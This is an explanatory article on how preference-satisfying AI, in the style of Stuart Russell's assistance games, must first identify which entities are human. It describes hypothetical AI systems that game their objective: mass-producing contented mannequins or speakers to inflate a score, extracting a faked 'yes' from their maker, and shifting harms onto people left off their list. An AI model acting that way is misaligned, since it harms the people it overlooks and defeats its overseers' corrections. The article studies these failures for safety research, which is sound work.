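# Mistakes about who is human in AI built to satisfy human preferences

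## What must an AI know about people before it can satisfy their preferences?

A preference-satisfying AI aims to fulfil human preferences as far as possible. The idea comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep capable AI systems from doing harm, and its best-known advocate is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Most of the literature on such systems deals with what people want and how a machine could find out. But the machine also needs to work out which things in its picture of the world are humans, and where one human ends and the next begins. An AI that gets this wrong could follow its goal exactly and still cater to a shop-window mannequin, ignore a man asleep under a coat, or count one woman twice.

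### A world model and a goal

Safety researchers often picture an AI as two parts, a world model and a goal. The world model represents what exists and predicts what will happen. The goal, also called the utility function, scores each outcome the world model describes. Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to vacuum at two in the afternoon. Its world model predicts a clean floor and a woken baby if it vacuums, and a dusty floor and a sleeping baby if it doesn't. Its goal scores both outcomes, and the robot chooses the action that leads to the higher score.

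The picture is useful for safety because it separates ignorance from bad aims. A robot that didn't know the baby was asleep needs a better world model, whereas one that knew but gave the baby's sleep no weight needs a different goal, and making it cleverer won't help. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that an accurate world model serves any well-defined objective. A more capable AI therefore has reason to improve its model whatever its goal, but no similar pressure moves the goal towards what people want.

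Few real systems keep their world model separate from their goal. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses "world model" for any learned representation that captures enough of an environment to support understanding, prediction or decisions, and notes that a single network can both predict events and choose actions. On that view, a language model, which learns by predicting text, may have an implicit world model. Its goal is harder to locate because, as Russell (2024) stressed in *AI*, developers train language models to imitate people, not to optimise a fixed objective.

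For the world-model half, at least, there is a proof. Richens and colleagues consider an agent in a finite environment that it can observe in full. The agent can pursue chains of up to n sub-goals, and its chance of success is never less than (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. They then offer it either-or choices between sub-goals. Each choice reveals which option the agent has the better chance of achieving, and from enough choices they can reconstruct the probability P of any transition in the environment, with an error of at most

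√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

So an agent that performed as well as the best possible agent on chains of 51 sub-goals would have to encode the probability of a fifty-fifty event to within 0.1. An agent that looks only one step ahead need not have learned such probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), from Dovetail Research, extends the result to agents that see only part of their world and to agents that act partly at random, though estimates from the random agents are less accurate.

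The theorem guarantees only predictive information. It takes the list of possible states as given, and it doesn't show that the agent plans with the model, let alone that the model contains an entry marked "human".

### Russell's proposal

In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues that outside the laboratory people can seldom write their objectives down completely and correctly, and that a capable machine will pursue the faulty version anyway. The usual example is King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for.

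Russell's replacement rests on three principles. The first is that the machine's "only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." The second is that the machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and the third is that human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. The formal version is the assistance game, in which a human and a robot share a payoff that only the human knows. Such a robot has reason to ask before acting, to leave alone anything whose value it doesn't know, and to let people switch it off.

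In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) set out and dispute three assumptions behind proposals of this kind. The first is that people act, roughly, to satisfy their preferences. The second is that an AI does right by one person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences. The third is that an AI serving many people should satisfy some combination of their preferences.

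All these assumptions mention a person, but none provides a way to identify one. Russell's plain-language account in Science Focus, *How to make AI that works, for us*, opens its list of conditions with "The world contains a human and a machine." Technical work starts the same way. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) begins with two agents, "an assistant and a human". In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a human and a robot take turns, and the robot doesn't know the human's objective, but the human's identity is never in doubt. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which scaled the method up, has roughly 10^400 possible goals for the human but only one candidate for who the human is.

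This simplification is reasonable because the researchers set up the game and know which player is the human. An AI operating in a city has no one to tell it who is human.

### The step before the preferences

Written out in full, the goal requires the AI to go through the entities in its world model, decide which are humans, infer what each of them wants, and combine the results. In symbols:

U = Σᵢ c(i) · u(i)

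Here i runs over the entities in the world model. The factor c(i) is how far entity i counts as a human, from 0 for a lamp-post to 1 for a person, and u(i) is how well an outcome meets the preferences the AI has inferred for i. In a household of two, dinner at seven might score 0.9 for one person and 0.4 for the other, while dinner at eight scores 0.6 for both. If c(i) is 1 for both people and 0 for the furniture, dinner at seven has the higher total, 1.3 to 1.2.

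The closest published formula to this one is in Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which defines an AI's utility as the average of the values that a set of humans assign to an outcome. Each value lies between 0 and 1, so nobody can outvote others by expressing stronger preferences. Hibbard suggests defining the set by "an explicit list compiled by the designers". That amounts to setting c(i) by hand, at 1 for everyone on the list and 0 for everything else, and the AI still has to find the listed people in its world model.

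Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, describes the same gap in moral philosophy. Utilitarians had long defined the good as a sum of everyone's utility, sometimes with a weight for each individual, which has the same form as the formula above. But they took the individuals as given, as if people stood outside the physical world. Oesterheld illustrates the problem with cellular automata, grids of cells that change state by fixed rules. Nothing in such a grid marks off an agent, so one has to decide which patterns matter and what preferences, if any, each has. Instead of listing the agents, Oesterheld sums the utility of every pattern at every moment, hoping that meaningless patterns will be indifferent to everything and so never affect a choice. Oesterheld concedes that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the sum.

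A c(i) of 0.3 could mean that the AI thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the shape by the door is a person, or that the AI is sure what the shape is and gives it three tenths of the weight it would give a person. The sum treats the two alike. That does no harm when the AI must decide on the spot, but it is a mistake when the AI can look more closely first. Russell makes a parallel point about preferences, that averaging over one's uncertainty is legitimate only when no further evidence is coming. A robot that doubts whether the shape is a person should turn on the light, but more light would not change a 0.3 that measures how much the thing matters. Russell's second principle makes the machine uncertain about what humans prefer, but leaves open whether it is also uncertain about which things are humans.

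### Working out what someone wants

To get u(i), the AI reasons backwards from behaviour. Korinek and Balwit give an everyday case in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022): a driver who sees someone walking straight up to a crosswalk infers that the person wants to cross, without any study of leg movements. The usual formal rule, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe under the name Boltzmann rationality, is

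P(a) ∝ exp(β · V(a))

where P(a) is the probability that the actor takes action a, V(a) is the expected value of that action to the actor, and β measures how reliably the actor picks what it wants. Say that tea is worth one unit more than coffee to someone. At β = 0 they choose at random and take tea half the time. At β = 1 they take tea 73 per cent of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99 per cent. The AI runs this in reverse. It watches the choices and asks which values would make them likely.

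A finite β allows for mistakes. Russell gives the example of a chess player who blunders. A machine that assumed every move was deliberate would infer that the player wanted to lose, but one that allows for error can attribute the blunder to the difficulty of chess.

The rule has known weaknesses. Real people err systematically as well as at random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations cannot rule out absurd ones, such as that people reliably choose the opposite of what they want. Choices also reveal only the product of β and V, so a careless person with a strong taste for tea can choose in the same way as a careful person with a mild one.

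The more serious limitation is that the rule works on anything that behaves. Korinek and Balwit call an entity an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, and they include firms and governments. Russell applies the word even to thermostats. Given the record of a thermostat set to 20 degrees, the rule would yield a firm preference for 20 degrees. The inference step therefore cannot be relied on to catch an earlier mistake about who is human, such as including the thermostat.

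### Three kinds of error

Any rule or learned component that decides whether an entity is human can be called a person detector. It could be a camera system, or a line in a program that treats every account holder as a person.

A **false positive** is something non-human that the AI counts as human. For example, a delivery robot might mistake a mannequin in a shop doorway for a person and wait for it to step aside. In the formula, c(i) is high where it should be 0.

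A **false negative** is a human whom the AI does not count as human. For example, a cleaning robot might mistake someone asleep under a blanket for a heap of bedding. Then c(i) is at or near 0 when it should be 1, so the sleeper's preferences count for little or nothing in the sum.

An **individuation error** is counting one person as several, or several people as one. For example, a family's digital assistant might record a woman as two people because it has both a work address and a home address for her.

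A person detector that checks entries one at a time can miss individuation errors. Both of the woman's entries describe a human, so the detector will find nothing wrong with either. The error is in how the AI has divided the world into entities, which it must do before it can apply c(i). Merging people can also make the AI infer the wrong preferences. If the assistant takes identical twins for one person, and one twin always drinks tea while the other always drinks coffee, it sees a single customer who picks at random and concludes that this customer either doesn't care or can't choose.

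### Why the error falls between the two parts

Some mistakes about who is human come from ignorance, a defect in the AI's world model. If the cleaning robot has no idea that there is anyone under the blanket, its beliefs about the bed are false. Other mistakes are in the connection between the AI's predictions and its goal, even though the predictions and the goal's wording are both right. An AI can predict perfectly that a mannequin will not move, speak or eat, and still treat it as a human because the word "human" in its goal has become attached to a class of things that includes mannequins.

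Designers could avoid that connection by defining the goal in terms of what the AI's sensors report, but Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued that such agents would stop caring about the world if given a device for rewriting their own sensor readings, because they would use it. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed defining the goal over the learned world model instead. In one of the paper's two worked examples, the agent scores points by matching a hidden variable that its sensors don't show. Tampering with the sensors would make its estimate of that variable worse, so it leaves them alone.

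Before an AI can satisfy people's preferences, it must match a description of those people to structures in its world model. Designers write the goal before the AI has learned this model, so they cannot specify in advance which part of it will represent a given person. Hibbard's sample goal is worth 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. To use it, the AI needs a specification of John Smith, perhaps a name and address, a physical description and some photographs, and a procedure for finding the structure in the model that fits. It needs a similar specification and procedure for "human". *The Pointers Problem* observes more generally that agents infer trees, rocks and cars from raw sense data, and that goals are mostly about such inferred things.

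Hibbard acknowledges that a specification may match nothing in the model, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking. A wrong match is more troublesome because the agent can carry on, inferring preferences for the structure it found and acting to satisfy them.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) states that if people could express the entirety of their preferences to a robot, there would be no misalignment of values. This holds in the paper's model, where there is one human and the robot's task is to serve that human. But if an AI's world model contains many candidates for who is human, the AI could have a complete and accurate account of what humans want and still provide those things to the wrong recipients.

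*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a design sketch from 2022, is unusual in giving the matching step its own component. One module learns the world model, an "operator recognition" program picks out the human whom the AI is to serve, another module infers that human's utility function, and an action selector then chooses what to do. The paper's claim of success assumes that the designers have correctly specified the human in the world model and pointed to it. Even a correct match may not last. Hibbard expects AIs in the physical world to keep learning, and notes that as the model changes, the structures that the goal's terms refer to may change too. An AI could start with the right people and later lose some of them, even if nobody changed the wording of its goal.

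## How does a wrong list of humans change what the AI does?

Suppose a plan would give nine people 1 unit each of what they want and leave a tenth person 50 units worse off. Its true score is 9 − 50 = −41, so a preference-satisfying AI that counts all ten people will refuse it. If the tenth person is missing from the AI's list of humans, the same plan scores +9 and the AI carries it out. This happens even if the AI predicted exactly what the plan would do to the tenth person, because its goal multiplies that person's loss by zero.

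In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on outsiders without their agreement or any compensation. Korinek and Balwit use the idea to distinguish an AI that does what its operator wants from one that does what society wants. In one of their examples, the operator of a social network learns that its recommendation system is polarising users and keeps it running anyway. That operator chose whose interests to serve, but when an AI fails to recognise some people as human (a false negative), nobody chose the resulting externality, because the designers meant to include everyone. The rest of the system can also appear to work well. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats the question of whose interests count as separate from how well the objective is written and how much of the system people can see. An AI can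 perform almost perfectly, in full view, and still serve one group at another's expense.

### Costs drift towards whoever is missing

Many plans don't affect a person missing from the list. But an AI that searches for the best plan has a reason to find one that takes something from that person, because their loss doesn't count against the plan.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* proves a more general point. In its model, a human cares about several things that compete for limited resources, but gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of them. If the robot pursues that goal until it settles on a final state, everything the goal omits ends up at its lowest possible level. This happens because, as long as anything omitted is above its minimum, the robot can still move resources from it to something the goal mentions.

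The paper is about the different things one person values, but its result can be extended to several people if each quantity is the welfare of a different person and everyone draws on the same resources. In the paper's worked example, the squares of four quantities may add up to no more than 100. If nobody's welfare can go below zero, an AI that counted four people equally would give each of them 5, for a total of 20. If it missed one person, it would give the other three 5.77 each and that person nothing, yet the total would fall by only 13 per cent, to 17.3.

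How bad this gets depends on how low the floor is, which for a person left off the list might be a dusty flat or death. A second theorem in the paper sets out conditions under which, for any given level, a low enough floor means the robot will eventually bring overall welfare below that level. The assumption about shared resources also matters, since a robot that clears snow from the pavement for nine neighbours clears it for the tenth too, whether or not it knows the tenth exists.

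### Probabilities and cut-offs

A person detector's output will often be uncertain. Suppose the AI assigns a credence (degree of belief) of 0.4 to the tenth entity being a person and multiplies the possible loss of 50 by that credence, a method known as credence weighting. The plan then scores 9 − 0.4 × 50 = −11, and the AI refuses it. At a credence of 0.1, the plan scores 9 − 0.1 × 50 = +4 and goes ahead. The break-even credence is 9/50, or 0.18. If the harm were 100 instead of 50, it would be 0.09. So the worse the possible harm, the lower the credence needed to stop the plan.

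An alternative is to use a cut-off, counting anything with a credence above 0.5 as a full person and ignoring everything else. With a credence of 0.4, the tenth person is ignored and the plan scores +9. It would score the same if that person's loss were 5,000.

Cut-offs handle mannequins better than credence weighting does. Suppose a department store contains ten people and 90 mannequins, and an AI gives each mannequin a 0.02 chance of being human. Credence weighting gives the mannequins 90 × 0.02 = 1.8 units of weight out of 11.8, about 15 per cent, while the cut-off gives them none. With 500 mannequins, credence weighting would give them as much weight as the ten people.

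Whether that 15 per cent is a mistake depends on where the 0.02 comes from. If the detector is well calibrated, about two in every hundred things it scores at 0.02 are people. A crowd of 90 such figures would then contain 1.8 people on average, and 15 per cent would be the right weight for them. In this shop all 90 are plastic, so they should get no weight.

It also matters whether the AI doubts each of the 90 figures separately or has one doubt that covers them all. In both cases each figure has a 2 per cent chance of being human, and the expected number of humans is 1.8. If the AI doubts each figure separately because the light is poor, the chance that at least one is a person is 84 per cent. If it is unsure whether things of this sort count as human at all, there is a 2 per cent chance that all 90 do and a 98 per cent chance that none does. With separate doubts, the AI needs to take care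 around every figure, but it could settle a shared doubt by asking a shop assistant one question.

### What a mannequin seems to want

The mannequins' share of the weight would be harmless if the AI thought they wanted nothing. But an AI using the Boltzmann rule will infer preferences for a mannequin, just as it would infer that a thermostat prefers 20 degrees. Suppose the AI checks a mannequin a thousand times and finds that it has never moved, although as far as the AI knows it could have stepped aside each time. With the reliability β at 1, the chance of a thousand stays in a row would be about 1 in 800 if staying were worth 5 units more than moving, and 96 per cent if it were worth 10 units more. The evidence therefore favours the stronger preference, and the longer the mannequin stands there, the stronger the preference for staying that the AI will infer.

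The rule represents things without preferences poorly. At β = 0, the lowest value in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), choices are random, so something that wants nothing would be expected to act randomly instead of staying still.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an actor that always chooses the opposite of what it wants, and another that wants nothing and behaves as it does regardless. Both readings fit any fixed pattern of behaviour. A mannequin could love standing still, not care, or want to walk away but always do the opposite. Mannequins do in fact want nothing, but that reading fits a living person's behaviour just as well.

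Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. The prediction that it will stay put comes true, but Dennett objects that everyone already knew what the lectern would do and made up its desires to suit. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this kind of objection into a calculation. It starts at even odds and compares how well a thing's behaviour fits the pursuit of some goal with how well it fits a plain rule linking inputs to outputs. This tests how far the thing pursues any goal, which *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) distinguishes from which goal it pursues. A mannequin should come out as a device, since "it does nothing" predicts its behaviour perfectly, but a man asleep in a chair could be classed as a device for the same reason.

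Without such a filter, the mannequins can outweigh the shoppers. Suppose the shop's robot considers widening the aisles, which is worth 1 unit to each of ten shoppers, and believes that each mannequin would lose 10 units if moved. With each of the 90 mannequins weighted at 0.02, the plan scores 10 − 90 × 0.02 × 10 = −8, so the robot leaves the aisles narrow.

Limiting the strength of preferences, as Hibbard does by keeping every value between 0 and 1, may not help. Suppose the AI stretches each candidate's preferences so that its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. Wider aisles might be worth only 0.02 to a shopper, who also cares about health, family and work, so the ten shoppers gain 0.2 in total. The AI infers only one preference for each mannequin, to stay where it is, so moving a mannequin lowers its score from 1 to 0. Even after the discount for doubt, the 90 mannequins lose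 1.8 in total.

### One person with two accounts, three people with one

In the earlier household of two, dinner at seven (0.9 and 0.4) narrowly beat dinner at eight (0.6 each). Now suppose that the person who prefers eight has a work account and a personal account, and the AI mistakes the accounts for two people. Seven scores 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.7 and eight scores 1.8, so dinner moves to eight. Averaging doesn't fix this, because eight still wins by 0.60 to 0.57. The duplicate here is accidental, but someone could also create fake identities on purpose. With copies of minds, it is debatable whether counting twice would be an error.

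An AI that mistakes several people for one gives their preferences too little weight. Suppose three flatmates share an account, and a plan would make each of them 4 units worse off and each of ten neighbours 1 unit better off. The true score is 10 − 12 = −2, but an AI that counts the flatmates as one person gets 10 − 4 = +6 and goes ahead with the plan.

As with the twins who looked like one indecisive customer, the merged preferences may also make no sense. Korinek and Balwit recall Condorcet's observation of 1785 that a group voting on pairs of options can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Say the flatmates choose films by majority vote:

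- Ana ranks comedy first, then thriller, then documentary.
- Ben ranks thriller first, then documentary, then comedy.
- Cat ranks documentary first, then comedy, then thriller.

Comedy beats thriller, thriller beats documentary, and documentary beats comedy, each by two votes to one. No set of values for the films can fit all three results. If each pairing comes up equally often, the inference rule's best fit gives all three kinds the same value and attributes the choices to chance. The AI concludes that this viewer has no preference among the three kinds, although each flatmate has a definite ranking.

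Assuming that the viewer chooses very reliably would be worse in another way, because the AI would draw a firm conclusion from one evening's film. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting β, the assumed reliability, too high is particularly harmful when inferring what someone wants. That paper is about the biases and slips of individuals, but a shared account produces a similarly erratic record.

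### Adding up or averaging

Some designs, including Hibbard's, average people's scores instead of adding them. Others could use only the worst-off person's score, which Korinek and Balwit describe as the Rawlsian option, after the philosopher John Rawls. The choice determines which errors raise the AI's score. Suppose the AI's policies affect ten people, nine of whom score 8 on some scale of satisfaction while the tenth scores 1. The table shows how the overall score changes if the AI leaves out the unhappy person or counts ten mannequins as full people.

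| Whom the AI counts | Sum | Average | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten people | 73 | 7.3 | 1 |
| Only the nine happy people | 72 | 8.0 | 8 |
| The ten people and ten mannequins at 2 | 93 | 4.65 | 1 |
| The ten people and ten mannequins at 10 | 173 | 8.65 | 1 |

An AI that maximizes total preference satisfaction can raise its score by wrongly counting non-humans as human, as long as their satisfaction scores are above zero, while one that maximizes the average can do so by leaving out people who are less satisfied than average.

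The contrast isn't perfect, because very contented mannequins also raise the average, and a sum rises when the AI leaves out someone whose score is below zero, as happened with the person who stood to lose 50. The effect of a wrong list on the sum therefore depends heavily on where the designers put zero. If they took 5 off everyone's score in the table, the unhappy person would be at −4, and the sum would be 23 with that person and 27 without.

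Looking only at the worst-off protects the unhappy person for as long as the AI counts them as human, but it also gives the biggest jump, from 1 to 8, if the AI stops counting them. A single false positive could also do damage. If the AI believed that a mannequin was a desperately unhappy human, the mannequin would become the worst-off "person", and the AI would set policy for everybody by its imaginary wishes.

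### Chance errors and errors that the search picks out

If an AI's human detector misses one person in a hundred, at random, in a city of a million, the AI counts about 99 per cent of the benefits of a plan to improve the tap water. It counts about the same share for every rival plan that affects the whole city, so the plans' ranking hardly changes. Random errors matter more when a plan falls heavily on a few people, because missing one of them can change the sign of the plan's score.

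Suppose the AI now compares a thousand plans. It scores 999 of them correctly, and the best of those is worth +8. The remaining plan is the one that harms a person missing from the list by 50, so the AI scores it at +9 when its true value is −41. Because the AI chooses the highest score, it picks the one plan it scored wrongly, even if it doesn't know about the error or intend to exploit it. The more plans it compares, the more likely it is that at least one has such an error in its score.

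This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are.

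Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to errors that are related to the true goal. They write the measured score as M = G + ξ, where G is the true value and ξ is the error, and represent harder optimisation by looking only at options that score above an ever higher threshold m. When G and ξ both follow bell curves, very large errors are vanishingly rare. The average true value of the options above a high threshold is then about

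(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · m

where a is the variance of the true value, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, this comes to 0.8m, so four fifths of each extra point of score is real. They call this case benign. The score is flawed, but chasing it still pays.

Their other example has heavy tails, so huge errors are rare but not extremely rare. The options with the largest errors also tend to have the least true value. Above a high threshold m, the average true value is roughly (η/m)^(k−1), where η is the smallest possible error and k is larger when big errors are rarer. With η = 1 and k = 3, it is about 0.01 at a threshold of 10 and 0.0001 at a threshold of 100. True value can't go below zero in this example, so the formula describes benefits shrinking toward zero rather than a catastrophe.

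An AI with a wrong list of humans could miss some people or include things that aren't human. If there is a fixed set of people to find, the harm from missing some of them may be terrible, but it is limited to the worst that could happen to everyone missed. The harm from false positives has no obvious limit if the AI can create more of them.

An AI that can manufacture things might make mannequins to raise its score. Suppose a contented mannequin scores 10 and has a weight of 0.02, so that each one adds 0.2 to the sum. Five hundred of them add 100, more than the 73 that the ten people contribute. If mannequins are cheap to make, the highest-scoring plan is to mass-produce them. If the AI maximized the average instead of the sum, making mannequins would still raise its score as long as they seemed happier than the people. Excluding anything with a weight below 0.5 would rule out these mannequins,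 but it would also give the AI a reason to make more lifelike ones.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They reason that human preferences are complicated, so errors can grow in many directions in any formal stand-in for them, and that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. As they acknowledge, the proofs cover only particular distributions, and this is a big gap. Not knowing how common large errors are is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that they are common. Majka and El-Mhamdi list measuring them in real applications as future work.

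The argument also requires an AI with a wide choice of actions. A heating controller with three settings is unlikely to find an elaborate way to sacrifice a tenant missing from its list of humans. Greater capability can also help, since a more capable AI may be better at detecting people as well as searching for plans. If its mistakes come from ignorance, it may correct them faster than it finds plans that depend on them. The argument is most convincing when the word "human" in the goal refers to the wrong things, because better predictions then don't correct the error, while the search for plans still gets stronger.

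### Which errors more data will correct

Many errors go away if the AI keeps watching. The sleeper under the blanket wakes up and makes coffee. The mannequin is still in the same doorway a week later, and a shop assistant carries it away. The work account and the personal account use the same phone and are never used in two places at once, which suggests that they belong to one person.

The flatmates are a harder case. The AI might work out that three people use their account, but only if it allows for the possibility that people share accounts. If it assumes one person per account, another year of films will only make it more confident that this person has no consistent taste.

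Maier and colleagues sort a trained system's errors by source. Some errors arise because the training data are only a sample of the world, and others arise because the system can't represent the right answer or because training stopped short of the best solution. Adding data directly reduces only the sampling error, and only if the data are representative. More data won't correct a wrong objective.

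A system's data can become less representative when people it serves badly stop using it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, consider services such as speech recognition, which often work badly for people with minority accents. When those people leave, they stop supplying data, so the next version may serve them worse. In one simulation, two groups of the same size began with similarly accurate service, and users left in proportion to the errors they met. Small random differences were enough to make the groups unequal, and after 500 rounds one group supplied almost no data and had a high error rate.

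*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) describes the same loop, in which decisions learned from the remaining users grow less accurate for the group that is leaving. Overall figures may not show this decline. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that average accuracy can improve while a badly served group shrinks, because the group then contributes fewer errors.

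These systems all treated their users as human. In a preference-satisfying AI, poor service and missing data would still reinforce each other, perhaps more strongly. A frustrated user of a speech recogniser disappears from the data by leaving, but someone the AI doesn't count as human can stay, shout and wave, and still contribute nothing to its estimate of what humans want. The AI would treat the shouting as noise in the environment or an obstacle to plan around. LaCroix sees a milder version in predictive policing based on biased arrest records, where the communities most affected are the least able to get the system corrected.

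Human oversight helps only if someone on the list notices the mistake. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a human who watches the results and regularly revises the robot's goal can, under certain conditions, guarantee steady improvement. But the robot has to accept that human's instructions, so a person missing from the list can't make the revisions.

The people the AI does count can also protect the missing person by caring about them. Suppose the tenth person's loss would distress each of the other nine by 2 units. The plan that scored +9 now scores 9 × (1 − 2) = −9, so the AI rejects it, even though the tenth person still has no weight of their own. If the distress were less than 1 unit each, the plan would go ahead. This protection is weakest for people nobody knows or thinks about, such as a stranger sleeping rough under a pile of coats, who is also hard for a person detector to detect.

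## Can an AI learn what "human" means from examples?

Designers who can't define "human" could instead show an AI thousands of labeled photographs of humans and non-humans and let it infer the category, which is how most image-recognition systems learn. This works well when new cases resemble the examples but can fail when they don't.

Suppose each example is described by four yes-or-no features: whether it is warm, moves, has a face and talks. That allows 16 combinations, and 2^16, or 65,536, ways of dividing them into humans and non-humans. If the designers label ten of the combinations, 2^6 = 64 divisions still fit every label, differing only in how they classify the six unlabelled combinations. Only a built-in leaning, known as an inductive bias, can lead the AI to one of the 64. Real images allow far more divisions. In *Magical Categories* (2008), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky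 pointed out that there are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels. The number of ways to sort them into two groups is 2 raised to that number.

An inductive bias can be wrong for some time before anyone notices. Yudkowsky retells a well-known story, possibly untrue, in which US Army researchers train a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then sorts another 100 photos perfectly, but it does no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photos. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

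A reader in a 2012 discussion of *Magical Categories* gives a simpler case. An AI shown examples of cats and rocks might learn to separate warm things from cool ones, and would then misclassify a dead cat or a warm hearthstone. Adding dead cats and hot stones to the examples would fix this, but people don't think about heat when they tell cats from rocks, so they might not think to add them. Similarly, a person detector that had learned "warm and upright" would correctly tell shoppers from mannequins but miss someone lying in the snow.

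In all these cases somebody knows the right answer, and better examples would teach it to the AI. Yudkowsky's more distinctive claim is that in some cases the facts don't determine the answer.

### Poisons, kidneys and brains

That argument, also from 2008, begins with the example of poison. The appearance of hemlock, cyanide, carrots and water doesn't show which are poisons. A substance is a poison because of what it does to a human body, so the category is more complicated than "red" or "heavy". But a substance can still be tested by giving someone a dose and seeing whether they die.

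Yudkowsky then compares a poison that destroys a kidney with one that destroys nearly all of the brain, leaving just enough to keep the body breathing as long as a hospital feeds it. Most people would call the first poison dangerous and the second fatal, even though both destroy an organ and leave a breathing body. Yudkowsky argues that predicting the world doesn't require anyone to class one victim as alive and the other as dead. People do so because they care much more about brains than about kidneys.

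This is a little too quick as an argument about prediction. Losing a brain changes almost everything a person does, so even an observer with no interest in human welfare would notice that one patient talks and the other doesn't. But the observer wouldn't need to call a warm, breathing body "dead".

The harder case is a poison that severely damages the brain without destroying it. Yudkowsky has in mind Terri Schiavo, a brain-damaged woman in Florida whose husband and parents fought in court for years over whether to remove her feeding tube. She died in 2005, after it was removed. A DNA test would have shown that Schiavo was biologically human, and a scan could show how much of her cortex remained. But no one could tell from either result whether she was still a person without first deciding that DNA, or cortex, is what matters.

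Yudkowsky calls a category "unnatural" if its boundary depends sensitively on the values of whoever draws it. "Person" is an unnatural category because people use it to decide, among other things, whose killing is murder. The boundary still isn't arbitrary, and Yudkowsky thinks people should settle it by moral argument informed by the relevant facts. He rejects the claim that a fact such as human DNA makes the argument unnecessary.

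### Cases that nobody showed the AI

Yudkowsky argues that an AI trained on correctly labelled pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not learn from them whether switching off Schiavo's life support would be murder. No Greek went on breathing for years with most of the brain gone, so "alive if breathing" and "alive if capable of thought" would give practically the same labels. More Greek pictures wouldn't help, because the labellers never had to choose between the two rules.

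Even if only one person in a million is such a patient, the problem may not be small, because a powerful AI can create new cases as well as meet them. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. An office worker who finds an odd piece of bent wire can check whether it holds papers together, which is what the worker needs paperclips for. For the AI, paperclips are the goal itself, so it has no such check. Its designers show it paperclips and near misses such as staples, and it learns to sort them well. Later it forms a plan to make paperclip shapes the size of molecules. The designers never thought to tell it that these don't count, so it fills the universe with them.

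The same could happen with "human". Everyone in a set of training examples might be made of flesh, talk, have wants and have had parents, while the mannequins have none of these features. An AI can't tell from these examples which features matter. That is harmless while the features occur together, as they do in nearly everything now on Earth. But an AI that mass-produced contented mannequins to raise its score would only need to copy the features its detector responds to. If talking is enough to count as human, it could fill warehouses with cheap speakers that report perfect satisfaction.

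When people use "human" as a description, they can disagree slightly about where the category ends without confusing each other, because they seldom meet borderline cases. Small disagreements matter more when the category is part of an AI's goal, because the goal gives the AI a reason to create such cases.

### Why the AI can't simply ask

An obvious remedy is for the AI to ask its maker whether a doubtful thing is human, and count it if the maker says yes. In reply, Yudkowsky points to the words "ask", "me" and "say 'Yes'". Each is another category the AI would have to learn, and the remedy makes all three part of the goal.

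"Ask" might include showing the maker a photograph of a mannequin taken from a flattering angle. "Me" might include a recording of the maker, an identical twin, or the maker after brain surgery. "Say yes" might include a yes under threat, or the sound of the word from a loudspeaker. If the AI's score depends on getting a yes, it has a reason to find the easiest way to get something that counts as one. A rule that it must also ask whether the asking was fair would use the same three terms again, so the problem is a regress. "Me" is especially difficult for an AI that doesn't know which things are humans, because the remedy first requires it to find one.

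The regress is most convincing against an AI whose goal is to be told "yes". An AI that treats the "yes" as evidence about something else has no reason to fake it, just as someone who wants to know whether a child has a fever has no reason to warm the thermometer. Russell's machines are meant to treat human behaviour as this sort of evidence. A shop robot that asks an assistant whether a motionless figure is human will normally get a true answer and gain nothing by corrupting it. But if the robot asks to find out whether the figure is human, its goal must already refer to humans in some way that doesn't depend on the answer.

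### Hibbard's happy faces

*Magical Categories* criticises a proposal by Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, to build machines whose basic emotion would be "unconditional love for all humans". Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their values. A preference-satisfying AI could get its person detector in the same way, as a category learned from examples and then built into its goal.

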